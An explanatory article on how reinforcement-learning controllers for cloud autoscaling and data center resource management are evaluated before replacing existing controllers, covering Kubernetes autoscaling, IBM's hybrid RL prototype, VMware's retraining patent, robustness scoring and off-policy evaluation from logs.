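# How reinforcement-learning controllers for cloud and data center systems are tested before they replace the controller in charge

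## What a learned controller does and what it would replace

Cloud services run on large pools of shared machines, and software makes most of the minute-by-minute decisions about those machines, such as how many copies of a service to run, which machine gets which job, and how hard the cooling works. A controller is a program that repeatedly observes such a system and changes its settings or resources. Most controllers in production follow rules that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. Since the 1990s, researchers have also tried to train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software improves its decisions by trying actions and scoring the results. An operator who wants to use a learned controller (the candidate) already has another one running (the incumbent), and has to judge before switching whether the candidate is safe and does the job better.

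### A control loop with a 15-second step

An autoscaler is a controller that adds and removes copies of a service as demand changes. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system for running services across a cluster of machines, has one built in, and Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the official documentation, gives the procedure. Every 15 seconds by default the autoscaler reads a measure of load, such as average processor use, and computes

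new number of copies = ⌈current number × measured load ÷ target load⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Four copies at 90% processor use with a target of 70% give 4 × 90 ÷ 70 = 5.14, so the autoscaler starts two more and runs six. It does nothing when the measured load lies within 10% of the target. Before removing copies it looks back over five minutes of its own recommendations and uses the highest, so that a brief lull does not shut down copies the next burst would need.

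A learned autoscaler occupies the same place in the loop and replaces the formula. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, describe a compact one, also with a 15-second step. At each step the controller receives six numbers: processor use, memory use, the request rate, the response time that 95% of requests stay under, the share of requests that fail, and the number of copies. These six numbers are the state. The controller then takes one of five actions, which change the number of copies by −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, and here it is a neural network. After each action comes a reward, a single number that training tries to make as large as possible:

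r_t = −(0.01 × copies_t + 1.0 × v_t)

Here v_t is 1 if the service missed its service-level objective (SLO) in that step and 0 otherwise. The SLO is a target that requires response time to stay below a limit and no more than 5% of requests to fail. With these weights, the penalty for one missed step equals the penalty for keeping one extra copy for 100 steps, or 25 minutes.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm looks past the next reward. It maximizes the expected discounted return,

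E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ],

which is the average, over everything that chance may bring, of all future rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward five minutes (20 steps) ahead counts for 82% of its face value, and at γ = 0.9 for only 12%. The sum over time gives a learned autoscaler a reason to act before trouble arrives. Take γ = 0.99 and one extra copy that runs for five steps, at a discounted cost of about 0.049. If that copy lowers the chance of a missed SLO in the fifth step by more than about five percentage points, starting it raises the return, even though every reward before then gets slightly worse.

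A learned controller has to find a policy with a high return without being told in advance how the system responds. *Auto-scaling Web Applications in Clouds*, a survey by Qu et al. (2016), found that Q-learning was the most common algorithm for this. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which yields a reward r and a next state s′, it moves Q(s, a) toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Early autoscalers stored these estimates in a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can produce estimates for states that did not occur in training.

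The same terms apply to scheduling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Job Scheduling and Resource Management in Cloud Computing* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a state that covers what each job needs and what each machine has free, an action that assigns a job to a machine, and a reward that is usually a weighted mix of goals such as cost, speed and energy. The whole setup is formally called a Markov decision process. It assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, which does not always hold in real systems. For example, the six numbers above include the current request rate but not the previous one, so a policy given only these numbers cannot distinguish rising traffic from falling traffic at the same level.

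### The controllers already in charge

Threshold rules are the most popular kind of autoscaler among public cloud providers, according to *AI-based Resource Allocation* (2020). A typical pair, from Qu et al., adds two servers when processor use reaches 70% and removes one when it drops below 40%. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do. But because the steps are fixed, a step that suits a small service is too small once the service has grown. Adding one server to four raises capacity by 25%, while adding one to ten raises it by only 10%. Choosing the thresholds also takes someone who knows the application. The Kubernetes formula uses steps that grow with the service, but someone still has to choose the target.

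Other operators use queueing models. An engineer describes the service as a queue, with assumptions about how requests arrive and how long each one takes, and works out the fewest servers that keep response times acceptable. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, one server completes an average of μ per second, and the mean response time is 1/(μ − λ). A server that can complete ten requests a second responds in half a second on average when eight arrive per second, and in one second when nine arrive. The model captures how sharply delay grows as spare capacity runs out. But it requires each request's processing time, which Qu et al. list as hard to measure, and *AI-based Resource Allocation* adds that queueing models usually assume a stationary system, one whose statistics do not change.

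A supervised forecaster learns from past records to predict load or resource needs, and a fixed rule turns the prediction into capacity. Google's Autopilot comes close to this type. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the main autoscaler on the company's internal cloud, where it sets the number of tasks in a job and the processor and memory limits of each task. Its basic method computes statistics on past use, giving older data less weight, with the weights halving every 12 hours for processor use and every 48 hours for memory. A second method runs many variants of that calculation and picks whichever would have served the job best in the past. Rzadca and colleagues say this second method borrows ideas from reinforcement learning, while Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, class it as supervised.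 Slack, the gap between what a job reserves and what it uses, was 23% for jobs under Autopilot and 46% for jobs that people managed by hand. Autopilot also cut the number of jobs severely affected by running out of memory to a tenth. By 2020 its jobs accounted for more than 48% of resource use across Google's machines, so a candidate controller there would have to outperform a much stronger system than a pair of thresholds.

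The usual scheduler for placing jobs on machines works in two steps, as Asenov, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Score*. It first filters out machines that cannot take the job, for instance because they lack memory, then scores the rest on several criteria, usually weighted equally, and picks the machine with the highest total. Asenov and colleagues, who work at Huawei, raised the question of how safe a fully learned scheduler would be in production. They kept the existing scheduler and used reinforcement learning only to tune the weights, so the learned part would replace much less than the whole controller. In simulation, their method improved performance by 33% on average over fixed weights.

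The case for a learned controller is that a hand-tuned rule does not adapt to its workload, considers only one step at a time and cannot express decisions with many linked parts, such as how to assign a thousand jobs to machines. Khilji and colleagues write that a learned policy can in principle adapt, plan ahead and make such decisions. Papers report large gains over hand-tuned rules in simulators.

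### From autonomic computing to deep reinforcement learning

The idea of systems that manage themselves once administrators have set the goals is older than the current methods. Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed it in March 2001 under the name "autonomic computing". In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) divided the work of such a manager into monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, all drawing on shared knowledge about the system. They also warned that test systems as large and complex as real ones would be virtually impossible to build, and that new elements might instead have to be tested in place, running alongside trusted ones with a similar function.

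*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning in computer systems* (Schaarschmidt, 2020) traces reinforcement learning in this area back to network routing experiments in the 1990s. In 2006 Tesauro and colleagues used a small neural network to allocate servers, with offline learning before the policy took control, according to *ARGOS* (2026). In 2016 Mao and colleagues trained DeepRM, a deep reinforcement-learning scheduler, on a simplified simulated cluster, and later work handled data-processing jobs with many dependent stages. In 2020 Schaarschmidt described a "deployment gap" between research and practice, which he attributed partly to simplified workloads, simulators that outsiders could not inspect and comparisons with untuned rules. In June 2026 Khilji and colleagues wrote that production systems still did not use reinforcement learning for this work at scale.

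### Why a candidate needs a test

A reinforcement-learning controller improves by making mistakes, and on a live service those mistakes affect customers. Qu et al. warn that learning autoscalers perform poorly while they are still learning and that the length of this phase is hard to predict. Some systems can tolerate a little of this poor performance. Google's cluster software has a published maximum expected rate for evicting tasks, and because the actual rate is lower, Autopilot can use the difference to experiment with a task's limits. A service without such an allowance needs a candidate controller that has already learned elsewhere.

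A controller trained away from the live system faces workload shift, meaning that demand on the live system differs from demand in training. A software release, a marketing campaign or a new customer can change traffic abruptly. Reinforcement learning is also known for finding unintended shortcuts in its training environment, as Asenov and colleagues note. A policy that scores well by using a shortcut may do badly where the shortcut does not exist.

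The reward can also leave out things that matter to operators. In the formula above, v_t is 1 whether response times are slightly over the limit or the whole service is down, and there is no penalty for repeatedly starting and stopping copies. Khilji and colleagues give the example of a published autoscaler that put a weight of 0.90 on service quality, 0.09 on resource cost and 0.01 on reconfigurations. The learned policy made roughly 1,500 reconfigurations per test window, compared with 56 for a threshold rule. The difference barely changed the combined score, though an operator would have noticed it on the first day.

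Delay causes another problem. A new copy takes time to start, so in the earlier example the four original copies may still show 90% at the next reading. A naive controller would add two more copies, and another two 15 seconds later. Kubernetes prevents this by counting copies that are still starting as idle. The average becomes (4 × 90 + 2 × 0) ÷ 6 = 60%, below the target, so the autoscaler adds no more. A learned policy has to learn during training to wait for new copies to start. If copies start faster in the simulator than on real machines, it won't learn to wait long enough.

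Some actions cannot be undone. When Autopilot raises a job's memory limit, some of the job's tasks may no longer fit on their machines. Google's cluster software then stops lower-priority tasks to make room and moves them to other machines, where they can displace tasks of even lower priority. Lowering the limit again does not restore the interrupted work.

Finally, an engineer cannot read a neural policy the way she reads a threshold rule. A network the size of the one Zhang and colleagues used, with six inputs, two layers of 256 units and five outputs, contains about 69,000 adjustable numbers, none of which corresponds to a threshold such as "70%". Schaarschmidt lists predictable performance as one advantage of simple rules and hand-designed models. An engineer can work out on paper how a threshold rule will respond to a new traffic pattern, but she has to run the network to see how it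 will respond.

### Delay, reversibility and risk by task

How much these problems matter depends on what the controller controls. Khilji and colleagues profile five classes of task, with ratings based on judgment rather than measurement. The ratings are still useful for ordering the tasks.

| Task | What the controller sets | Delay before the effect shows | Reversibility | Risk of a wrong action | Status in production |
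|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing and routing | Share of traffic sent to each server | Seconds | High | Low | Hand-written rules |
| Scaling | One copy or unit more, one fewer, or no change | Seconds to minutes | Partial | Medium | Rules with some machine learning (Autopilot) |
| Resource allocation | Amount of each resource per job | Seconds to minutes | Partial | High | Learned control only in simulation |
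| Placement and migration | Which machine runs which service | Minutes to hours | Low | High | Hand-written rules |
| SLO-driven control | Several settings at once, to meet service targets | Variable | Very low | Very high | Largely unexplored |

If a routing policy sends too much traffic to one server, response times rise within seconds and the policy can shift traffic back with its next action. A bad placement may take hours to show, for instance when two services on one machine slow each other down only at the evening peak, and moving one of them is itself disruptive. By the time a trial exposes the mistake, users may therefore already have been harmed. Scaling mistakes fall between these two. An operator can remove a surplus copy of a service at once, but after removing one too many must wait for a replacement to start, which delays users.

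The table omits cooling, where the controller sets things like fan speeds and water temperatures. Judging by basic physics, cooling is closer to placement than to routing. Air, water and metal take time to warm up, so a poor setting can look harmless at first. The operator can easily change the setting back, but that does not restart machines that have already shut down from heat.

The tasks that are safest to experiment on are roughly those where a learned controller offers the least improvement. Khilji and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning has its most credible results in load balancing and simple scaling, where ordinary rules already perform well and the gain rarely justifies the cost of running a learned component.

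### The acceptance question

Write π₀ for the incumbent's policy, π for the candidate's, and D for the conditions the operator expects, including traffic, delays and machine failures. Let J_D(π) be the expected discounted return when π is in control under those conditions. The operator should accept the candidate if

J_D(π) ≥ J_D(π₀), and π breaches no hard limit under D.

A hard limit is a condition, such as a maximum temperature or a contractual SLO, that the controller must meet however much it could save by breaking it. It needs its own clause because a return is an average, so savings can offset violations. Under the reward formula above, ignoring the discount, running two fewer copies for 50 steps exactly offsets one missed SLO. Khilji and colleagues call it a category error to treat an SLO as another term to trade off, and propose constrained decision processes, in which the algorithm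 maximizes the return only among policies that respect the limits.

Nobody can observe J_D directly, so every test estimates it for some approximation of D. The π₀ in the test also has to resemble the controller actually in charge. Khilji and colleagues found that one learned autoscaler's advantage shrank about 42-fold when they replaced a crude threshold rule with a Kubernetes-style controller as the baseline.

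An operator who works from estimates can accept a candidate that is worse than the incumbent or reject one that is better. Accepting a worse controller tends to lead to slow responses and outages, which people notice. Rejecting a better one causes no visible failure, because the company just keeps paying for machines it does not need. Autopilot's 23% slack, compared with 46% for manually managed jobs, suggests how large that waste can be. For a given amount of evidence, a stricter standard makes wrong acceptances rarer and wrong rejections more common. Rzadca and colleagues found that for the owner of a job, the harm from too few resources typically far outweighs the benefit of reserving less, which argues for strictness wherever a mistake would do serious harm or be slow to show. A lower standard seems reasonable for routing, where a bad decision may last only seconds.

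Several kinds of evidence help show whether a learned controller is ready to replace the incumbent. Records of the incumbent's past decisions can be used to estimate how the candidate would have done. Simulators can be used to compare the candidate with well-tuned rules, and worst-case searches and formal proofs can help check whether it stays within hard limits. In live trials, the operator first only logs the candidate's decisions, then lets it control a small part of the system. Further evidence comes from the candidate's behavior after the switch, with a trusted controller ready to take over, and from reports of failures in production.

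## Keeping the learner apart from the live system

A reinforcement-learning controller can learn from the results of actions that another controller took. An operator can leave the existing controller in charge, record its decisions and their results, and train a new one from those records on another machine, so that a partly trained controller never runs the service customers use. Researchers at IBM tried this on a small data center in 2006. VMware, which sells software for running data centers, later described a version in which a copy of the deployed controller keeps learning elsewhere while the service runs.

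### IBM's prototype data center

The IBM team's earlier controller learned on the running system, where it chose a random allocation of servers one time in ten to learn the effect. This reduced performance only slightly in a simple setup, but the team expected the loss to grow with the complexity of the task. In *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation*, Tesauro, Jong and colleagues (2006) therefore took the learner off the system. A policy based on a queueing model made all the decisions, and the learner trained on the records afterwards.

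The prototype had eight identical servers and three applications. Two were copies of Trade3, a benchmark that imitates an electronic trading site, and the third was a long batch computation that could pause and resume on any server. Every five seconds a central program, the arbiter, set how many servers each application got. Each trading application had to keep at least one, which left 28 possible splits. The reward was revenue under service-level agreements, contracts that tie payment to performance. A trading application earned up to 50 units per interval when it responded quickly and lost up to 150 when it was slow. The batch job's payment ran from −70 with no servers to +68 with six.

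The machines and software were real, but a program generated the traffic. In "open-loop" tests, requests arrived at random times, at average rates between 10 and 400 a second, no matter how slow the site became. In "closed-loop" tests, between 5 and 90 simulated customers each waited for a response before sending another request, so the site received fewer requests when it was slow.

For open-loop traffic the incumbent applied the simple queueing formula from the previous section to each server. With demand spread evenly over n servers, the predicted mean response time was

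R = 1/(μ − λ/n).

A Trade3 request took 8.3 milliseconds of processing on average, so μ was about 120. At 300 requests a second, the formula gives a response time of 50 milliseconds with three servers and 22 with four. For each possible number of servers, the incumbent converted the predicted response time into an expected payment, then sent the list to the arbiter. The arbiter picked the split with the highest total expected payment. For closed-loop traffic, the incumbent predicted response times with a different queueing model.

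Training a candidate for a trading application took five steps:

1. The queueing policy ran the prototype while the software recorded the demand, the number of servers and the payment in every interval.
2. Offline, the team set up a small neural network with random weights. Its inputs were the current demand λ_t, the previous number of servers n_{t−1} and the new number n_t, and its output was Q, an estimate of the discounted payments to come.
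3. For each record, the training program computed a target, r_t + γQ(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), and nudged the network's output toward it.
4. The program repeated its pass through the records, typically 10,000 to 20,000 times, until the error stopped falling.
5. The network took the queueing model's place as the source of the list of values. The arbiter stayed as it was.

The target in step 3 uses a_{t+1}, the action that the incumbent actually took next. This rule is called Sarsa, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It estimates the future reward if the incumbent stays in charge after the current decision, whereas Q-learning assumes the best available action at the next step.

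The network had 12 hidden units and about 60 parameters, compared with about 69,000 in the autoscaler that Zhang and colleagues used. The discount factor γ was 0.5, so a payment 20 seconds ahead counted for 6% of its value. The inputs included the previous number of servers, so the network could learn the cost of changing an allocation itself.

### Why the incumbent's data can yield a better policy

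Tesauro and colleagues use the policy improvement theorem to argue that a policy trained on the incumbent's decisions can outperform the incumbent. They take the theorem from Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming in the 1950s.

Let Q₀(s, a) be the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the incumbent's policy π₀ from then on. Let V₀(s) be the return from following π₀ throughout. The candidate's policy π picks, in every state, the action with the highest Q₀. Since the incumbent's own action is one of the choices,

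Q₀(s, π(s)) ≥ V₀(s) for every state s.

So departing from the incumbent for one step and then handing control back never lowers the expected return. The same holds in the next state, so departing for two steps is at least as good as departing for one. Repeating the step gives, with all actions chosen by π,

V₀(s₀) ≤ E[r₀ + γV₀(s₁)] ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V₀(s₂)] ≤ … ≤ V_π(s₀),

where V_π is the return with the candidate permanently in charge. An operator can then run π, collect new traces and repeat the whole procedure. In theory this stops yielding gains only when the policy is optimal.

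The theorem applies only if Q₀ is correct for every action in every state, including actions that π₀ does not choose. Sarsa finds the correct values if, among other conditions, it stores them in a table and visits every entry often enough. Tesauro and colleagues list three ways their system departs from this theory: current demand does not capture everything that affects what happens next, a neural network replaces the table, and each application learns separately although the arbiter decides for all of them together. The theorem therefore gave them reason to expect improvement but did not guarantee it, so they had to measure it.

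### Results on the prototype

The team ran each queueing policy under nearly the same demand as the candidate trained on its traces. The table compares the two for the best queueing model in each kind of traffic. In half of the experiments, a server that switched applications was unavailable for 4.5 seconds, almost the whole interval between decisions.

| Traffic | Switching delay | Revenue gain of the learned policy | Average servers per trading application (queueing → learned) | Typical change in servers per step (queueing → learned) |
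|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | None | 10.0% | 2.27 → 2.04 | 0.578 → 0.464 |
| Open-loop | 4.5 s | 16.4% | 2.31 → 1.86 | 0.581 → 0.269 |
| Closed-loop | None | 11.9% | 2.38 → 2.24 | 0.654 → 0.486 |
| Closed-loop | 4.5 s | 27.9% | 2.36 → 1.95 | 0.736 → 0.331 |

Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the queueing models. They overestimated how much adding or removing one server would change response times, so the trading applications got slightly too many servers. The network learned revenue directly and moved some of that capacity to the batch job. In the open-loop test without delay, batch throughput rose by 12.7%, while the trading sites' mean response time rose by only 2.6%.

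The rest came from switching less often. Under heavy closed-loop load, the queueing model sometimes estimated that one trading application needed seven servers, while its estimate for the other wavered between one and two. The arbiter then flipped between a split of 7, 1 and 0 and a split of 1, 2 and 5. Each flip moved six servers and left them idle for 4.5 of the next five seconds. The traces recorded many of the incumbent's flips and the revenue they lost, so the network trained on them learned to hold the busy application at a steady five servers.

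The learned policy's apparent gain depends heavily on the controller it is compared with. In open-loop traffic without delay, it outperformed a queueing model by 30.6%, but by only 10.0% when the model smoothed its estimate of server speed over recent intervals. Both gains were statistically significant. An operator who saw only the larger figure might credit reinforcement learning with an improvement that could mostly have been achieved by simple averaging.

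Tesauro and colleagues tested each candidate by putting it in charge of the prototype, which was harmless because the customers were simulated. On a commercial service, the same test would expose real users to an untried policy. The experiment therefore shows that offline training can work, but not how to approve the resulting policy safely. Tesauro and colleagues were still investigating commercial uses at IBM. They also noted that a hardware upgrade or a new contract would make the learned values obsolete, in which case the operator could put the queueing policy back in charge while collecting fresh traces.

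### VMware's twin

*Methods and Systems That Safely Implement Control Policies* (Vilcu, Rudy and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuous procedure, whereas IBM's was a single round of training. VMware filed this patent application (US20240046069A1) in October 2022. It covers learned controllers, which VMware calls agents, that manage distributed applications and the machines that run them.

An agent first trains in simulators and in special training environments. After deployment it runs in a "controller mode", in which it neither explores nor changes its own policy. It only acts and records traces. Each deployed agent has a twin, a second agent that learns from those traces. The patent examiner's summary of the claims, available through Prosecution Insights, a website that tracks patent applications, fills in how an update travels between them. Applied to the autoscaler with a 15-second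 step from the previous section, one round could go as follows:

1. The deployed agent runs the service for a day and records the state, action and reward at each step, which produces 5,760 records.
2. The twin, on a separate computer system, turns the records into training sets for its policy and for a set of prediction networks. The prediction networks estimate the reward and the next state that an action will bring.
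3. The twin trains its own copies of these networks. Nothing it does at this stage affects the service.
4. The deployed agent receives the update, presumably the twin's new weights, and installs it. From the next 15-second step the new policy controls the service, and its records feed the following round.

An operator would want a test between the last two steps, but neither the abstract nor the examiner's summary of the claims mentions one. The design restricts what a deployed agent may do through lookahead planning, action budgets and constraints, which might stop some of the harmful actions a bad update would otherwise cause. These restrictions would not reveal that the new policy is somewhat worse than the old one, for instance because it always keeps two more copies than the service needs.

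In October 2025 the examiner rejected all 20 claims, judging that they cover an abstract idea, which can't be patented under US law. The rejection was not final, and Prosecution Insights still listed it as the latest action in April 2026. The examiner also found no earlier publication describing the same combination of parts. Neither finding concerns the controller's performance. The application describes a design, and its abstract gives no measurements.

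IBM's traces came from a queueing policy that engineers understood, whereas in VMware's loop, every policy after the first deployment learns from the decisions of the learned policy before it. If one version stops using an action, later versions receive no new evidence about it.

### Choosing between retrained controllers

Two of the inventors, Marius Vilcu and Asmitha Rathis, also worked on *Property-Driven Evaluation of RL-Controllers in Self-Driving Datacenters*, a 2022 workshop paper by Chakravarthy, Narodytska and colleagues that describes VMware's Aria Graph AI project. The project's controller adjusts a data center's use of resources, and in production it is retrained periodically on traces from customers' systems. After each round, someone has to decide whether to install the new controller, keep the current one or go back to an earlier one. The paper is about this decision, which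 the application's abstract leaves out.

The usual method is to compare controllers' average rewards on a set of test traces. Chakravarthy and colleagues object that two controllers can earn nearly the same reward on those traces and still behave very differently on other inputs, so they propose two additional scores.

The robustness score measures whether small changes in the input lead to large changes in the output. A controller with a low score might, for example, add servers at 71% processor use and remove them at 72%. For each sampled state, the test considers every state whose relevant features are within 5% of that state's. A controller that picks from a fixed list of actions passes if it chooses the same action in all of them. The score is the share of sampled states at which the controller passes.

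The monotonicity score is the share of traces with steadily rising measures of load for which the controller's output also moves steadily in one direction. This must hold for a range of values around the recorded ones as well as for the recorded values themselves. The engineer has to decide which measures of load should have this effect, and the property does not suit every controller.

Each check covers infinitely many inputs, so running the network on examples cannot prove that a controller is robust. The checks therefore use DeepPoly, a method that calculates bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. When DeepPoly proves a controller robust around a state, the result is certain. But because its bounds are wider than the true range, it can fail to prove that a robust controller is robust, so the robustness score may be too low.

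In one experiment the team compared four controllers trained about a week apart on similar workloads. Their rewards were almost equal, between 131.5 and 132.1, and their robustness scores were all between 98.0% and 99.0%. They differed more in monotonicity, where one controller scored 94.1% and the others between 86.1% and 88.1%. The same controller was also clearly the most robust when the team allowed larger changes in the input, although its reward of 131.9 was only the second highest.

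A second experiment compared five controllers trained at the same time on different workloads:

| Controller | Reward | Monotonicity | Robustness (inputs within 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132.1 | 87.2% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 123.2 | 88.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 134.4 | 83.6% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 127.7 | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 133.8 | 86.3% | 96.1% |

Chakravarthy and colleagues rule out controllers 2 and 4 because of their low rewards. They prefer controller 1 to controllers 3 and 5, even though its reward is 1.7% below the best, because the outputs of the other two become unstable under larger input changes.

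It remains unknown whether that is a good trade. All the data in both experiments came from a simulator, and the team did not test whether the chosen controllers did better on live systems. The comparison also left out the hand-written rules that such a controller would replace. Both properties measure steadiness rather than competence, so a controller that never changed anything would score perfectly on them. That is a good reason to follow the paper's advice and give reward the most weight, with the other scores as tie-breakers. The robustness test also starts from states in the training data, so it covers inputs close to past experience and provides little evidence about a large workload shift.

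### Actions the incumbent never takes

Suppose the controller in charge always runs four servers when demand is 300 requests a second. Its traces contain many examples of how four servers perform at that demand, but none of how three do. A neural network trained on those traces will still produce an estimate for three servers by extending patterns from the rest of the data, and that estimate may be badly wrong.

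Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes this worse, because it favors actions whose values the network overestimates. Suppose a state has five possible actions. The incumbent always takes the best one, which has a true value of 10, and the network estimates that value correctly. The other four each have a true value of 8, but the network has no data on them and is equally likely to estimate each at 5 or 11. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the four is estimated at 11 is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%. The candidate would then choose a worse action over the best one. The policy improvement theorem does not prevent this, because it assumes that the estimates are correct.

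A controller that learns on the live system would try the overrated action, see a poor result and lower its estimate, but one that learns only from fixed traces cannot. In VMware's loop, the learner can correct the estimate only after an update, once the deployed agent has taken the bad action on a customer's system and recorded the result. The deployed agent does not explore on purpose, but every new policy will take some actions that its predecessor did not, so each update tests those actions on a customer's system.

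Yet Tesauro, Jong and colleagues (2006) report in a companion paper, *Improvement of Systems Management Policies Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning*, that their method "surprisingly" needed no exploratory actions. The prototype probably made this easier than most systems would. It had only eight servers, and revenue varied smoothly with the number of servers, so a neural network could interpolate fairly well between recorded actions. The two trading applications also competed for servers, so the number each received at a given level of demand would have varied with how busy the other was. An autoscaler that applies a fixed formula to a single service produces much less variety. Tesauro and colleagues expected that general use of the method would probably require some exploratory actions at some point.

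Simulation can supply the missing actions, but only if the simulator is right about them. *Simulator-training for automated reinforcement-learning-based application-managers* (Nag, Yankov and colleagues, 2022), an earlier VMware patent, describes generating simulators from data collected on controlled systems. Such a simulator has the same gaps as the data unless engineers add knowledge from elsewhere. Another VMware patent, *Adversarial automated reinforcement-learning-based application-manager training*, proposes taking disadvantageous actions during training to force the learner into states that normal operation rarely reaches. According to the patent, this produces a more robust and complete policy than training on recorded operation or in simulators. The idea is plausible, but an operator would need a realistic test system on which bad actions do no harm.

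An operator who retrains often has to test often. Weekly retraining produces 52 candidates a year. If half of them are worse than the incumbent and the test wrongly passes 5% of those, about one bad update a year gets through. That policy becomes the incumbent, so the next candidate is tested against a weaker controller. A series of small losses could go unnoticed if each candidate is compared only with the version before it. Including the original hand-tuned controller in every comparison would expose such a decline, as long as someone keeps its settings up to date.

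## Estimates from the incumbent's traces

Off-policy evaluation uses traces of the incumbent's decisions to estimate how a candidate would perform, so the candidate doesn't have to run on the live system. Each record contains only the result of the action the incumbent took, so the result is missing whenever the candidate would have acted differently. The usual solution is to find the decisions in which both would have taken the same action and weight them to represent the rest.

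### Weighting logged decisions

Suppose the incumbent adds a server in 10% of cases, chosen at random, and the candidate always adds one. Of 1,000 logged decisions, about 100 match the candidate's choice. The estimate uses only those 100 and counts each ten times to make up for the 900 in which the incumbent did something else. If response times averaged 210 milliseconds after the matching decisions, the estimate for the candidate is 100 × 10 × 210 ÷ 1,000 = 210 milliseconds.

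The general method is importance weighting, also known as inverse propensity scoring:

V̂(π) = (1/N) Σ_i ρ_i r_i, with ρ_i = π(a_i | s_i) ÷ π₀(a_i | s_i).

Here r_i is the recorded outcome of decision i, and π(a | s) and π₀(a | s) are the probabilities that the candidate and the incumbent take action a in state s. In the example, ρ is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, or right on average, because an action that the incumbent takes with probability p appears in a fraction p of the records, and a weight of 1/p exactly cancels this.

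The estimate loses precision because the 1,000 records carry only about as much information as 100. The number of matches also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so 110 matches would be unremarkable, yet the formula would then give 231 milliseconds. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N brings the estimate back to 210. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes this variant, weighted importance sampling, as having lower variance but some bias in small samples, which disappears as the data grow.

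One log can serve many candidates. Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues (2017), in *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*, give the margin of error for K candidates at once as

√( (C ÷ εN) × ln(K/δ) ),

where C is a small constant, ε is the smallest probability that the incumbent gives to any action, and δ is the chance that the margin fails. At δ = 5%, going from one candidate to 1,000 makes the margin only 1.8 times as wide. In a live trial, by contrast, every candidate needs its own share of the traffic. Doubling ε halves the number of records needed, but it also means taking apparently poor actions more often.

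### An incumbent that never varies its choice

A fixed rule such as the Kubernetes formula always takes the same action in a given state, so that action has a probability of 1 and all others have a probability of 0. The estimate repeats the incumbent's result where the candidate agrees with the rule. If the candidate would choose a different action, the traces contain no records of that action to weight, and collecting more traces from the same rule doesn't help.

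A program that ignores this problem can produce a misleading estimate. Under the autoscaler reward in the first section, every reward is negative, so a candidate that disagrees with the incumbent in every state would get an estimate of 0, better than any real controller could achieve. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so a missing record counts as the worst possible outcome and the estimate tends to be too low.

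Research on recommendation and advertising systems faces the same obstacle. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that methods that rely on a randomized logging policy become severely biased without one. According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), Netflix deliberately gives a small fraction of its traffic artwork and similar material drawn at random from a known distribution. It logs the exact probability of each choice and uses those records to compare new models with the production model.

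Deciding how much to randomize involves a tradeoff, which Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) describe in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. Concentrating on actions with high rewards reduces the variance of the estimate, but may leave too few records of other actions that a candidate would take. In a cloud service, some random actions, such as removing servers at the evening peak, would also harm users.

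*Beyond IPS* (2026) deals with an advertising system that does not randomize. The paper has to assume that a given ad shown in a given context would earn the same average reward under every policy. This is fairly plausible for ads but less so for servers, because four servers receiving 300 requests a second perform differently if earlier decisions have left a backlog.

Lecuyer and colleagues pointed out that many computer systems already make random choices. Load balancers often pick a server at random, and some caches discard random items. Engineers can usually work out the probabilities from the code or estimate them from the log. The log must also contain whatever influenced the choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls this condition "sequential exchangeability". Suppose an engineer adds servers by hand before every big sale, but the log doesn't mention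 the sales. It would show extra servers followed by slow responses, and the estimate would wrongly make adding servers look harmful.

### When a decision changes the later load

Lecuyer and colleagues tried the method on three systems, and it worked well on one. That system was Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which waits for a set time before rebooting an unresponsive machine. The wait was then always ten minutes, the longest option, so the logs showed what any shorter wait would have led to. The researchers hid all but one randomly chosen outcome per case, estimated a new policy's performance from the rest, and compared the estimate with the result from the full logs. With 3,500 records, the median error was 8%, and about 95% of the errors were below 20%. The results convinced the Azure team to use the learned policies in production.

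For load balancing the team used Nginx, a widely used web server, to divide requests between two machines. Each machine slowed down as its number of open connections grew, and machine 2 was always slower than machine 1 by a fixed amount. A log of random routing produced these estimates:

| Routing policy | Mean response time estimated from the log | Measured live |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 s | 0.44 s |
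| Machine with the fewest open connections | 0.36 s | 0.38 s |
| Always machine 1 | 0.31 s | 0.70 s |
| Learned from the log | 0.32 s | 0.35 s |

The policy with the best estimate, which sent every request to machine 1, performed worst in practice. Half of the logged requests had gone to machine 1, which gave the estimate plenty of matching records, but all of them came from a time when that machine carried only half of the traffic. When it received all of the traffic, its response time more than doubled. The formula assumes that a decision doesn't affect the states that later decisions face. This is nearly true for reboots and Netflix's artwork but false for an autoscaler, whose purpose is to change the load on each server.

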